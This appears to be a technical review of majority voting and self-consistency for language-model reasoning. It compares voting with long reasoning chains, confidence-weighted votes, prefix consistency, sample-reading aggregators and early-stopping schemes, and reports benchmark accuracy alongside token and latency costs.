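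*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) measured the effect of a vote of five samples on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 97.3% to 99.0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 97.1% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.6% to 98.6%. For GPT-5, the vote corrected 18 answers and made no right answers wrong. Two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, gained 3.9 and 4.9 percentage points. Their votes changed far more answers in both directions. For the weaker model, the vote corrected 98 answers and made 58 right ones wrong.

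Ku concludes that the strongest models' errors are deterministic, because these models usually gave the same answer all five times. This doesn't fit GPT-5's results well, since the vote corrected 18 of its roughly 28 wrong first answers. But those first answers may have been unusually poor. In a separate run with one answer per question, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Claude Opus 4 97.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6%. Compared with those scores, the vote gained 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 points respectively, and used about five times as many tokens.

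### How much room for error is left

Gains are easier to compare as a share of the errors that the vote removes. If a single answer has accuracy $A_1$ and the vote has accuracy $A_N$, that share is

$$\frac{A_N - A_1}{1 - A_1}.$$

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used this measure to compare models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. As a share of the remaining errors, the gains were almost identical, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

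Althoubi's test included Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with their reasoning mode on or off, so the same model could be compared in both modes. Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter version, which makes a vote less useful on the problems the model gets wrong. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% across five benchmarks.

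Voting has more room to improve accuracy on harder benchmarks. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) drew 64 or 128 samples per question from open-weight reasoning models and estimated the accuracy at which a plain vote stops improving. Their questions came from recent mathematics competitions, including AIME and BRUMO, and from FrontierScience-Olympiad, which contains olympiad-level science problems. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones. The votes used 40 samples for PaLM and UL2, 15 for Gemini and 5 for the small DeepSeek model.

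| Measured by | Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UL2, GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| Iwase and colleagues | Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience | 9.1% | 14.2% | 5.1 | 6% |
| Iwase and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 33.8% | 50.0% | 16.2 | 24% |
| Iwase and colleagues | Ministral3-14B, BRUMO 2025 | 42.1% | 69.8% | 27.7 | 48% |
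| Wang and colleagues | PaLM, GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| Ku | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, law school test | 58.7% | 62.6% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Iwase and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 78.9% | 90.0% | 11.1 | 53% |
| Loo | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 1.6 | 80% |

When a model's single answers are more accurate, voting tends to remove a larger share of its errors, but there are fewer errors to remove. The gain in percentage points is therefore largest when the model is right perhaps a third to three quarters of the time. The small DeepSeek model is an exception, probably because it had only five samples per question and the test is multiple-choice, so its wrong answers could be spread over only a few options.

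The last part of the gain from voting takes by far the most tokens. GPT-OSS-120B needed about 45,000 generated tokens per FrontierScience question to get three quarters of the way from its single-answer accuracy to the highest accuracy voting can reach. It needed 107,000 tokens to get 90% of the way and 2.5 million to get 99% of the way.

Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *OMIBench*, tested image-reading models on more than 1,000 olympiad problems, each with its evidence spread over several images. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got about 50% right. With voting, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of samples doubled, and it had not levelled off in the range they tested.

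Voting does not always help, even when a model has room to improve. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote of three cost about three times as much as one answer and scored 2.5 points lower on GPQA. The paper attributes the drop to sampling noise, but a vote of three is no noisier than a single answer. More likely causes are chance and questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

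### Other ways to spend the same computing

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with other ways of using extra computing. These included having the model score its own samples and keep the best one, having it revise an answer several times, and having several copies of the model combine their answers. For two reasoning models, plain voting beat almost all of these methods on competition mathematics and GPQA with a similar amount of computing. For Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, the other methods sometimes did better than voting. But even with 256 samples, Llama did not match a version of itself that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

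They ran the most expensive methods only once, and one of their benchmarks had just 30 problems, so small differences mean little. They also left out scorers trained to pick the best answer. Ku trained one on 209 law school test questions with official explanations and had it choose among five samples from the small DeepSeek model. The scorer chose the right answer on 63.6% of 77 new questions, compared with 55.8% for majority voting. The difference is only six questions, but it suggests that a good scorer may beat voting where a model's own judgement does not.

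### Votes that count for more or less

Another approach keeps the samples but changes how much each vote counts. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines a rescue as a change that replaces the vote's wrong answer with a right one, and a regression as a change that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A method improves accuracy only if it makes more rescues than regressions, and two methods with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many regressions they make.

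When Wang and colleagues weighted samples by the model's probabilities, they matched the accuracy of a plain vote count only after adjusting the probabilities for length. With unadjusted probabilities, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 74.4% to 59.9%. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer solution gets a much smaller weight even if every step is sound. When they scored each answer by the average weight of its samples instead of the total, accuracy fell to 22.1%, because an answer that appeared once could beat one that appeared thirty times.

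Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. The signals included token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and words such as "maybe". None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain counting after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as plain counting 98.5% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the final answer was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong one with reasoning on.

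Althoubi's benchmarks had at most 500 questions and each vote used only eight samples, so the tests could easily miss an improvement of one point. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) found an improvement of that size in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, using 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with up to ten options. They drew 128 samples per question from a small Qwen model and split them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, but keeps its whole vote only if all eight samples agree. A group split 4–2–2, for example, keeps about 44% and passes the rest to groups whose reasoning reads similarly, which may pass some of it on again.

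Delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the questions where the groups were not nearly unanimous, it corrected 366 answers that the baseline got wrong and missed 185 that the baseline got right. The benefit came from moving votes away from uncertain groups. Adjusting the transfers for the quality of the receiving group did not help. The comparison somewhat favours delegation, because the baseline counted the 16 group votes instead of all 128 samples and treated every tie as a failure.

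Prefix consistency, the method of Iwase and colleagues, uses extra tokens to test each sample. It cuts the reasoning off after three quarters of its length, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the same answer comes out. Right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the rates were 66.0% and 22.3%. In the version that worked best on the hardest problems, an answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1, and an answer that appears only once gets 1/8.

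This can correct a vote that plain counting would lose. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a sample is right with probability $\pi$. Right answers reappear with probability $r_C$ and wrong ones with probability $r_W$. When the rewritten ending gives a different answer, both answers get the same small weight, so these cases cancel out. With many samples, the right answer therefore wins if

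$$\pi\, r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

At rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the threshold is about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. These rates are averages over many questions, and the threshold will be higher for a question on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to get 99% of the way to the plain vote's limit, across 20 pairings of model and benchmark, and 21 times fewer in the best pairing. These counts include the rewritten endings. The method did not help where a single answer was already close to the limit, as with the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2025. The improvements in accuracy were smaller. With five million tokens per question, GPT-OSS-120B reached 93.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 90.0% for plain voting. The user also waits longer,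 because the model can't rewrite an ending until it has written the first version.

### A model that reads all the samples

In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the samples back to a model, which compares them and writes a new answer, instead of counting final answers. They prompt the model to check each sample critically, not to follow the majority automatically, and to work the answer out again if every sample seems wrong. The software first shortens the reasoning texts, which would not fit into one prompt in full, and shuffles them so that the model does not come to favour a position.

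The table gives results with eight samples per question. BeyondAIME is a set of very hard competition problems. The last column, pass@8, is the share of questions that at least one sample got right.

| Model and benchmark | Average sample | Vote | Model reads all samples | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BeyondAIME | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Claude 4.5, BeyondAIME | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
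| Gemini 3 Pro, BeyondAIME | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| Claude 4.5, GPQA Diamond | 82.1% | 80.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 85.2% | 82.3% | 86.9% | 94.9% |

Reading the samples scored higher than the average sample in all six rows, while voting scored lower in four. Voting did better than reading the samples for Claude 4.5 on BeyondAIME, where it scored 70.0% to 68.3% with 16 samples. The test sets are small, so a gap of a few points can come from a handful of questions.

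In a larger test, they drew 16 samples for each of 10,000 questions from a 7-billion-parameter model, then had a model read the samples and give an answer. On questions where fewer than half of the samples were right, the reading model answered more than 500 correctly and about 1,400 incorrectly. A plain vote would also have got some of those 500 right, where the wrong answers differed from one another. On questions where more than half of the samples were right, the reading model got only about 30 wrong. The reading model doesn't have to be good at solving the problems itself. Qwen2.5-32B, which gets 12.8% on AIME 2025 by itself, still improved on the average sample when it read the 7-billion-parameter model's work.

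The reader mainly adds waiting time. Suppose eight samples of 10,000 tokens each run in parallel at 50 tokens per second, finishing after 200 seconds. If the reader then writes another 10,000 tokens, the output grows by only an eighth, from 80,000 to 90,000 tokens, but the wait doubles to 400 seconds. The reader also has to process the samples as input. Further rounds of reading raised the average accuracy in three tested models, but each round adds more delay.

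### When answers can't be counted

Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that voting could work on free text if software could measure whether two texts agree. A survey by Sakai and colleagues describes one way to do this, using a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers that follow from each other go in the same group, and the software can return an answer from the largest group. Comparing 20 answers in pairs takes up to 190 comparisons, each in both directions. Universal self-consistency avoids this by showing all the samples to the language model at once and asking it to choose the most consistent one. Like *HEAVYSKILL*, it adds a reading step, but here the model only has to select an answer.

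Grouping answers by meaning does not help if the most common meaning is wrong. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 99 answers to the question of who wrote the novel *Intensity*. "Stephen King" got 47 votes, and the right answer, "Dean Koontz", got 42. One answer was "Steven King", which exact text matching counts separately, but merging the two spellings would only increase the wrong answer's lead.

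The method trains a small ranking model on questions with known answers. The model scores each distinct answer on its length, its number of votes relative to the most common answer, and how close its meaning is to that of the other answers. It also considers whether the reasoning stays on topic and whether samples with the same answer follow similar steps. With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, ranking 18 samples beat a plain majority vote over 99. On MATH-500, where answers are easier to compare exactly, the method was only competitive with the others.

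Majority voting does not suit long, free-form answers, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not use it on their programming benchmark. The method in *HEAVYSKILL* does not need to match answers, but it had little effect on programming problems. GPT-OSS-20B solved 69.7% of them with an average sample and 69.2% after reading all its samples. On Arena-Hard, which scores open-ended chat answers by preference, four of the five models lost 0.1 to 1.0 points and the fifth lost 2.1. A chat request has many good answers, so the answer most like the others isn't necessarily the one people prefer.

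## Many short answers against one long one

With 8,000 tokens, a model can generate one long chain of reasoning or eight samples of 1,000 tokens each. At 50 tokens per second, the long chain takes 160 seconds, while the eight samples take about 20 if they run in parallel. For the same total number of tokens, the long chain is usually more accurate, up to the length at which more reasoning stops helping. When time is limited, sampling in parallel allows several times as many tokens before the deadline, and a vote among the samples can match the accuracy of a single chain that takes much longer.

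### The same number of tokens

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to keep to a length stated in the prompt. The training reward was 1 for a right answer, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested length, so missing by 500 tokens lowered the reward by 0.15. The same model could then answer a question in roughly 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens, which allowed a direct comparison between one long answer and a vote over shorter ones. For the same total number of tokens, the vote was almost always less accurate than the long answer. It was still more accurate than a single short answer, by more than 10% in some cases.

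One of their examples shows how a longer answer can help. The problem comes down to the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. In a 512-token answer, the model wrote the sum as 391,600 instead of 291,600 and gave 625.6 as the result. In a 3,600-token answer, it added correctly, checked the square root and gave 540. Seven short samples use about as many tokens as the long one, and a majority vote could have corrected this error if most of them had added correctly, but none of them could have included reasoning that takes more than 512 tokens.

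Aggarwal and Welleck used only one random seed for the votes, so small differences mean little. Their chains also stayed below 4,000 tokens, where accuracy was still rising by about the same amount with each doubling of length.

Voting did even worse on a task with many dependent steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a list. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The researchers had Gemma3-12B answer without writing out its reasoning, and sampled as many of these direct answers as they could with the compute used for one chain of thought. With two words per turn, the majority vote was slightly more accurate than a single direct answer and far less accurate than the chain of thought.

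Without written steps, the models in this test failed as soon as a turn contained two words, so the right total was probably seldom the most common answer. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in one turn when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100.

In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found the same ordering with much larger budgets. A single answer of about 60,000 tokens was about 34% accurate. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and revising one solution reached about 49%, and generating separate solutions in parallel reached about 45%. Revision was more accurate at every budget, but parallel generation finished sooner. Combining the two, with 16 rounds of revision in each of up to 16 parallel threads, gave the best results.

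### Problems that need a long chain

On some problems, short reasoning chains provide almost no useful information for a vote to combine. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies questions about networks of points joined by lines. The prompt lists the lines in random order and names a starting point and two possible end points. The start is connected to exactly one of them, and the model must say which, so a guess is right half the time.

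In the simplest version, the network consists of two separate paths of length $L$. Suppose each step of reasoning can look up only the neighbours of one point. Following the path from the start takes at most $L-1$ look-ups and always gives the right answer. With $(L-2)/2$ look-ups or fewer, a chain can't link the start to either end point and its accuracy is exactly one half, so voting over such chains doesn't help.

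The gap becomes exponential in a network with $d$ junctions in a row. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of length $l$ and one of length $2l$, and nothing at the junction shows which is shorter. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove two bounds for a model that explores outwards from the start:

$$\text{with } (1+\delta)\,2ld \text{ look-ups, some method has accuracy} \ge 1 - e^{-d\delta^2/2},$$

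$$\text{with at most } (1-\delta)\,\tfrac{3}{2}ld \text{ look-ups, every method has accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + e^{-3d\delta^2/4}.$$

The $\tfrac{3}{2}$ comes from guessing between routes of length $l$ and $2l$, which takes $1.5l$ look-ups on average, so a typical walk to the end takes $1.5ld$. Finishing with far fewer requires choosing the shorter route at an unusually large share of the junctions, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

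Suppose $\delta = 0.2$ and there are 200 junctions. One chain of $2.4ld$ look-ups can be right at least 98% of the time, while a chain half as long is right at most 50.25%. By the earlier rule of about $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples, a vote would need roughly 160,000 of the half-length chains, or 80,000 times as many look-ups as the single long one. With 100 junctions it would need only about 400 chains, so going from 100 to 200 junctions multiplies the number of votes by 400.

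Another theorem in the paper covers chains whose length stays fixed while the network grows. On large networks, a vote over any polynomial number of such chains is barely better than guessing. A chain of fixed length amounts to a circuit with a fixed number of layers, and counting the votes adds only a few more, so the whole vote is still a shallow circuit. The theorem relies on an assumption, standard in complexity theory but unproven, that shallow circuits of this kind cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with very little memory.

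The exponential result also assumes that a model can only look up one point's neighbours at a time, which isn't strictly true of real models. Experiments suggest that the assumption is reasonable. A small model that learned to write only the shortest route never produced a valid route through five junctions, while a model that learned to explore, hit dead ends and turn back solved the task perfectly. A random explorer has a 1 in 768 chance of following the shortest route through five junctions, so a system that sampled short chains and checked them would need hundreds of samples to match one long chain.

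Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on a small network. Accuracy stayed close to chance until the chain reached about 1,000 tokens, many of which the models used to describe their plan, and voting helped little below that length. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further brought smaller and smaller gains, and voting improved accuracy with fewer tokens. In practice, each sample should be long enough to have a good chance of solving the problem before any tokens go to extra samples.

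### When a longer chain stops helping

Early open reasoning models often gained no accuracy from writing longer answers. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) drew five answers per question from QwQ, LIMO, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate overall. When a model got the same question both right and wrong, its right answers were shorter on average, for every model and benchmark they tested.

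*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest reasoning chain was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen answer to the same question. Across all the benchmarks, the answer with the longest chain was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one.

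These comparisons don't prove that extra tokens cause the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) says a chain may run long because it started on the wrong track and the model is trying to recover, so cutting it short would not produce a right answer. But it also describes cases in which a model reached the right answer, abandoned it while trying to verify it, and followed a longer path to a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy on several problems from the AIME 2024 competition rose with the length of the reasoning and then fell.

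Zeng and colleagues also lengthened the reasoning directly by removing the final answer, adding "Wait" or "Alternatively" and letting the model continue, 40 times per problem. QwQ and the smallest R1 model became steadily less accurate. The other three models improved at first and then fluctuated. Revision turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 10% of the time, and two of the R1 models kept their wrong answer in at least 70% of cases. For the same number of tokens, ten parallel samples were more likely than the revisions to include a right answer. When the last revision counted as the final answer, revising stopped helping the 32-billion-parameter R1 model after about 10,000 tokens.

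The L1 study and this one lengthened the reasoning in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to plan for a given length, while Zeng and colleagues made models continue after they had finished an answer. The L1 chains were also much shorter, so they had more to gain from added length. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that beyond a certain point one long chain does worse than parallel samples with the same budget. It also cites a study of models working as agents in which a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

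One long chain takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens. The model relates each new token to all the earlier ones in its chain, so this part of the work grows with the square of the chain's length. Ignoring the prompt, one chain of 8,000 tokens involves about 32 million pairs of tokens, while eight chains of 1,000 tokens involve about 4 million. Total computation differs by less than eightfold, because the rest of the work per token doesn't depend on length.

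Zeng and colleagues used the link between length and accuracy to adjust the vote itself. If answer $i$ has $c_i$ votes and the samples that gave it average $l_i$ tokens, their shortest majority vote scores it as

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\log l_i}$$

and returns the answer with the highest score. The logarithm makes the effect of length small. Suppose one answer's samples average 16,000 tokens and another's average 8,000. The shorter answer's score rises by only about 8% relative to the other, which is not enough to overturn a one-vote lead among 16 samples. At such lengths, the method does little more than break ties in favour of the shorter reasoning.

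The measured gains are small. With 16 samples on 90 AIME problems, where one problem is worth 1.1 points, the method changed accuracy by −0.5 to +2.2 points relative to a plain vote across five models. On GPQA Diamond the change was 0 to +0.6 points. The method helps more with two samples, because a plain vote of two can do no better than a single answer. With two samples on AIME, it gained 1.6 to 4.2 points for four models and lost 1.6 for QwQ. Length alone is a poor guide when there are more samples. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model scored 62.0% when the shortest of 16 answers was returned, compared with 72.9% for the plain vote.

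### Where the vote overtakes the long chain

Anchan and Sen compare $N$ samples of $b$ tokens each with one chain of $Nb$ tokens. Let $\varepsilon_b$ be the probability that one sample is wrong, and $\varepsilon_\infty$ the error that remains however long the model thinks. As $N$ grows, the vote's error approaches the floor set by shared failures, and the long chain's error approaches $\varepsilon_\infty$. For all sufficiently large $N$, the option with the lower limit wins. In their simplest model, where a fraction $\rho$ of the draws is common to all samples, the floor is $\rho\varepsilon_b$ and the vote wins if

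$$\rho < \frac{\varepsilon_\infty}{\varepsilon_b}.$$

In their numerical example, a single sample is wrong 16.1% of the time, and longer thinking cannot reduce the error below 8%. The threshold for $\rho$ is therefore 0.497. At $\rho = 0.2$, three samples have an error of 8.8%, compared with 9.1% for a chain three times as long. Eleven samples have an error of 3.5%, while the long chain's error stays at 8%. At $\rho = 0.5$, the vote's error levels off at 8.05%, slightly above the long chain's 8%.

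Anchan and Sen also show how high the floor can be for a given correlation between samples:

$$\text{floor} \le \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_b(1-\varepsilon_b)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_b(1-\varepsilon_b) + (\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon_b)^2}.$$

If samples are wrong 5.5% of the time with a correlation of 0.12, the floor on the vote's error is at most 3.1%. A large enough vote is then certain to be more accurate than longer thinking if longer thinking is wrong more than 3.1% of the time. In the previous example, with $\rho = 0.2$, the floor could be as high as 19%, well above the 8% error of longer thinking. The vote could therefore be less accurate if the failures were concentrated on questions that most samples get wrong.

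The condition helps to explain the experiments. In the network problems, a long enough chain has almost no error left, while short chains are right about half the time, so the long chain wins. When a model keeps its wrong answers however often it revises them, the error stays high even with longer thinking, and a vote is more likely to win. But the theorem is about large $N$ and gives little guidance on choosing between three samples and one longer chain. It also assumes that more thinking never hurts, which favors the long chain, and it treats answers as only right or wrong, which ignores how votes scatter over different wrong answers. Anchan and Sen did not measure both limits for a real model. Doing so would require a test set on which one can raise the number of samples and the length of the reasoning separately until each stops helping.

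### The same waiting time

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, took a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and made it skip the long thinking phase that normally comes before its solution. They filled the thinking section with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to the solution. The solution still contains worked steps, not just a final number.

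In one of their examples, the model has to find $xy$, given that $x$ and $y$ are greater than 1 and $\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10$. If $a = \log_x y$, the conditions become $xa = 10$ and $4y/a = 10$. Multiplying them gives $4xy = 100$, so $xy = 25$. With thinking, the model reached 25 early on, then spent most of its 6,099 tokens on numerical checks before returning to 25. The version without thinking used 373 tokens.

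Ma and colleagues then used the time saved to sample in parallel. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, samples without thinking reached 55.79% after a selection step. One full answer with thinking scored 54.1% and took nine times as long. The parallel samples didn't necessarily use fewer tokens in total. If there were 16 of them, the most Ma and colleagues drew on this benchmark, their combined output was at most 16/9 (about 1.8) times that of the single long answer.

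The selection step weights votes by confidence, which Ma and colleagues measure by how sharply the model's probabilities favour particular tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. They rank the samples from most to least confident and give the one at rank $r$ a weight of $\sqrt{N-r+1}$, so with 16 samples the weights run from 4 down to 1. A plain vote on OlympiadBench scored 55.49%, still above the single long answer, so this result barely depends on the weighting.

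Letting the model think is sometimes a better use of the time than skipping the thinking. Ma and colleagues also let the model think, cut it off at a limit and took a vote over the answers it then gave. The table shows plain majority votes on OlympiadBench. The limits differ slightly in the first two rows.

| Token limit per sample, with and without thinking | Vote, thinking cut off at the limit | Vote, no thinking |
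|---|---|---|
| 800 and 1,000 | 32.64% | 50.00% |
| 2,000 and 1,800 | 52.37% | 53.12% |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 59.05% | 55.49% |

With very little time, voting over samples without thinking is far more accurate than voting over cut-off thinking, because a chain that stops after 800 tokens has often not reached a solution. At about 2,000 tokens the two are close. At 3,000 tokens, voting over cut-off thinking beats both voting without thinking and the single full answer. On this benchmark, much of the benefit came from sampling in parallel, and skipping the thinking helped mainly under the tightest deadlines.

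Formal proofs suit parallel sampling because the Lean compiler can check each one automatically. The table compares a single answer generated with thinking to the version without thinking. Latency is measured in tokens, and the total counts all output across the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Version | Theorems proved | Latency | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | With thinking | 34.84% | 7,767 | 743,956 |
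| MiniF2F | Without thinking | 36.38% | 1,200 | 190,349 |
| ProofNet | With thinking | 5.52% | 10,178 | 604,507 |
| ProofNet | Without thinking | 6.90% | 1,413 | 145,921 |

On these proofs, the version without thinking saved both time and tokens. Most of the saving came from shorter answers, since a single sample without thinking did about as well as one with it and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues do not know why thinking helped so little.

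The method was weak on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Skipping the thinking phase didn't shorten the model's output much there, and Ma and colleagues could not count matching programs, so they returned the sample with the highest confidence. This rule is unreliable. On the 2024 AIME problems, with a limit of 3,500 tokens and no thinking phase, its accuracy was 20.00%, compared with 46.67% for a plain vote.

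Some of the mathematics results rest on very few questions. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On AIME 2024, confidence weighting scored 50.00% and a plain vote scored 46.67%, a difference of one problem. On AMC 2023, an easier competition set, the scores were 85.0% and 77.5%, a difference of three problems out of 40.

Ma and colleagues also measured latency as the length of the longest output in tokens, averaged over the questions, rather than timing the answers. This measure includes the wait for the longest sample but not the slower steps of a larger batch, so on a single GPU a ninefold saving in tokens would be a smaller saving in time. With a separate GPU for each sample, the time saving would be close to ninefold, but more GPUs would be in use.

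## Stopping before every answer is finished

The result of a vote is often settled long before the model finishes the last sample. Software can draw samples in rounds and stop once enough of them agree. This saves tokens, but the user has to wait for one round after another. Alternatively, the software can start every sample at once and cut off the slow ones, which mainly saves waiting time.

### Sampling until the answers agree

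Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time. After each sample, the software counts the votes $v_1$ for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up. It then estimates the probability that the model really is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up. If $\theta$ is the leader's true share of the votes between those two answers, and every value of $\theta$ was equally likely at the start, the estimate is

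$$\Pr(\theta > \tfrac12) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}.$$

Sampling stops when this probability passes 0.95 or when the number of samples reaches a limit, usually 40. If all the samples agree, the probability is 0.75 after one sample, 0.875 after two, 0.938 after three and 0.969 after four, so sampling stops there. The leading answer needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two.

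The 0.95 threshold doesn't guarantee that the software finds the model's most likely answer 95% of the time. Because it checks after every sample, it has many chances to stop on a chance run of a less likely answer. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely answer gets the first four votes in 2.6% of cases ($0.4^4$), and later runs add to the errors.

In tests on 17 benchmarks, these errors barely changed the accuracy. On mathematics questions, Adaptive-Consistency drew 13.8 samples on average instead of 40, and accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 10.0 samples on average across the benchmarks, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7 because its answers agreed less often. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a method that alternates between reasoning in words and in program code, and stops early when the two agree.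 It still uses the 2023 rule as well, to stop when one answer becomes dominant without such agreement.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, proposed Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which draws samples in groups called windows. Each window has five samples, or eight for the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. If all the answers in a window match, the method returns that answer. Otherwise it draws another window, up to a limit of 40 samples, or 64 for MATH. If no window is unanimous, it takes a majority vote over all the samples.

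If the model gives its most common answer with probability 0.9, a window of five samples is unanimous 59% of the time, and the software draws about 8 samples on average. If the probability is 0.6, only about 8% of windows are unanimous, and the software draws about 30 samples on average. The savings therefore depend on how often the model repeats its most common answer. GPT-4 used an average of 7.98 of 40 samples on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 42.4 of 64 on MATH, with the same accuracy as the full vote on both. The small Llama-2 model, which got only 7.7% of MATH problems right, used an average of 62.5 of 64 samples.

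An answer that the model gives less than half the time can also fill a window by chance. For a window of eight, the probability is at most $(1/2)^8$, or 0.4%. (Li and colleagues give 0.2%, but their approximation is too low for such rare events.) For a window of five it is at most 3.1%, and each further window adds another chance. A window's probability comes near these limits only when the model gives the answer almost half the time, which is true of few questions. Early stopping and the full vote returned the same answer at least 99.1% of the time on the three benchmarks where Li and colleagues compared them.

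Drawing one sample at a time can also be expensive when the prompt is long. The prompts in these tests contained worked examples and were about 500 tokens long for GSM8K. Adaptive-Consistency sent the prompt again for every sample, while Early-Stopping Self-Consistency sent it once for each window of five samples. With GPT-4, at the prices of the time, a GSM8K question cost 23.2 cents with a full vote, 15.0 cents with Adaptive-Consistency and 7.7 cents with Early-Stopping Self-Consistency. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Adaptive-Consistency cut the output by 72% but cost slightly more than the full vote, at 0.87 cents instead of 0.84. Storing the processed prompt for reuse would remove much of this disadvantage.

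### What the rounds cost in waiting time

Suppose each sample takes 10 seconds and the hardware can generate 40 samples in the same time as one. The table shows how long the user waits.

| Method and question | Samples | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, any question | 40 | 10 s |
| Adaptive-Consistency, all samples agree | 4 | 40 s |
| Adaptive-Consistency, never confident enough to stop | 40 | 400 s |
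| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, first window agrees | 5 | 10 s |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, second window agrees | 10 | 20 s |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, no window agrees | 40 | 80 s |

On the easy question, Adaptive-Consistency uses a tenth of the tokens but takes four times as long. On the hardest questions, both methods save no tokens, and the user still waits for every round. Blend-ASC has the same drawback for a single user, as do rules that draw one sample at a time until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes.

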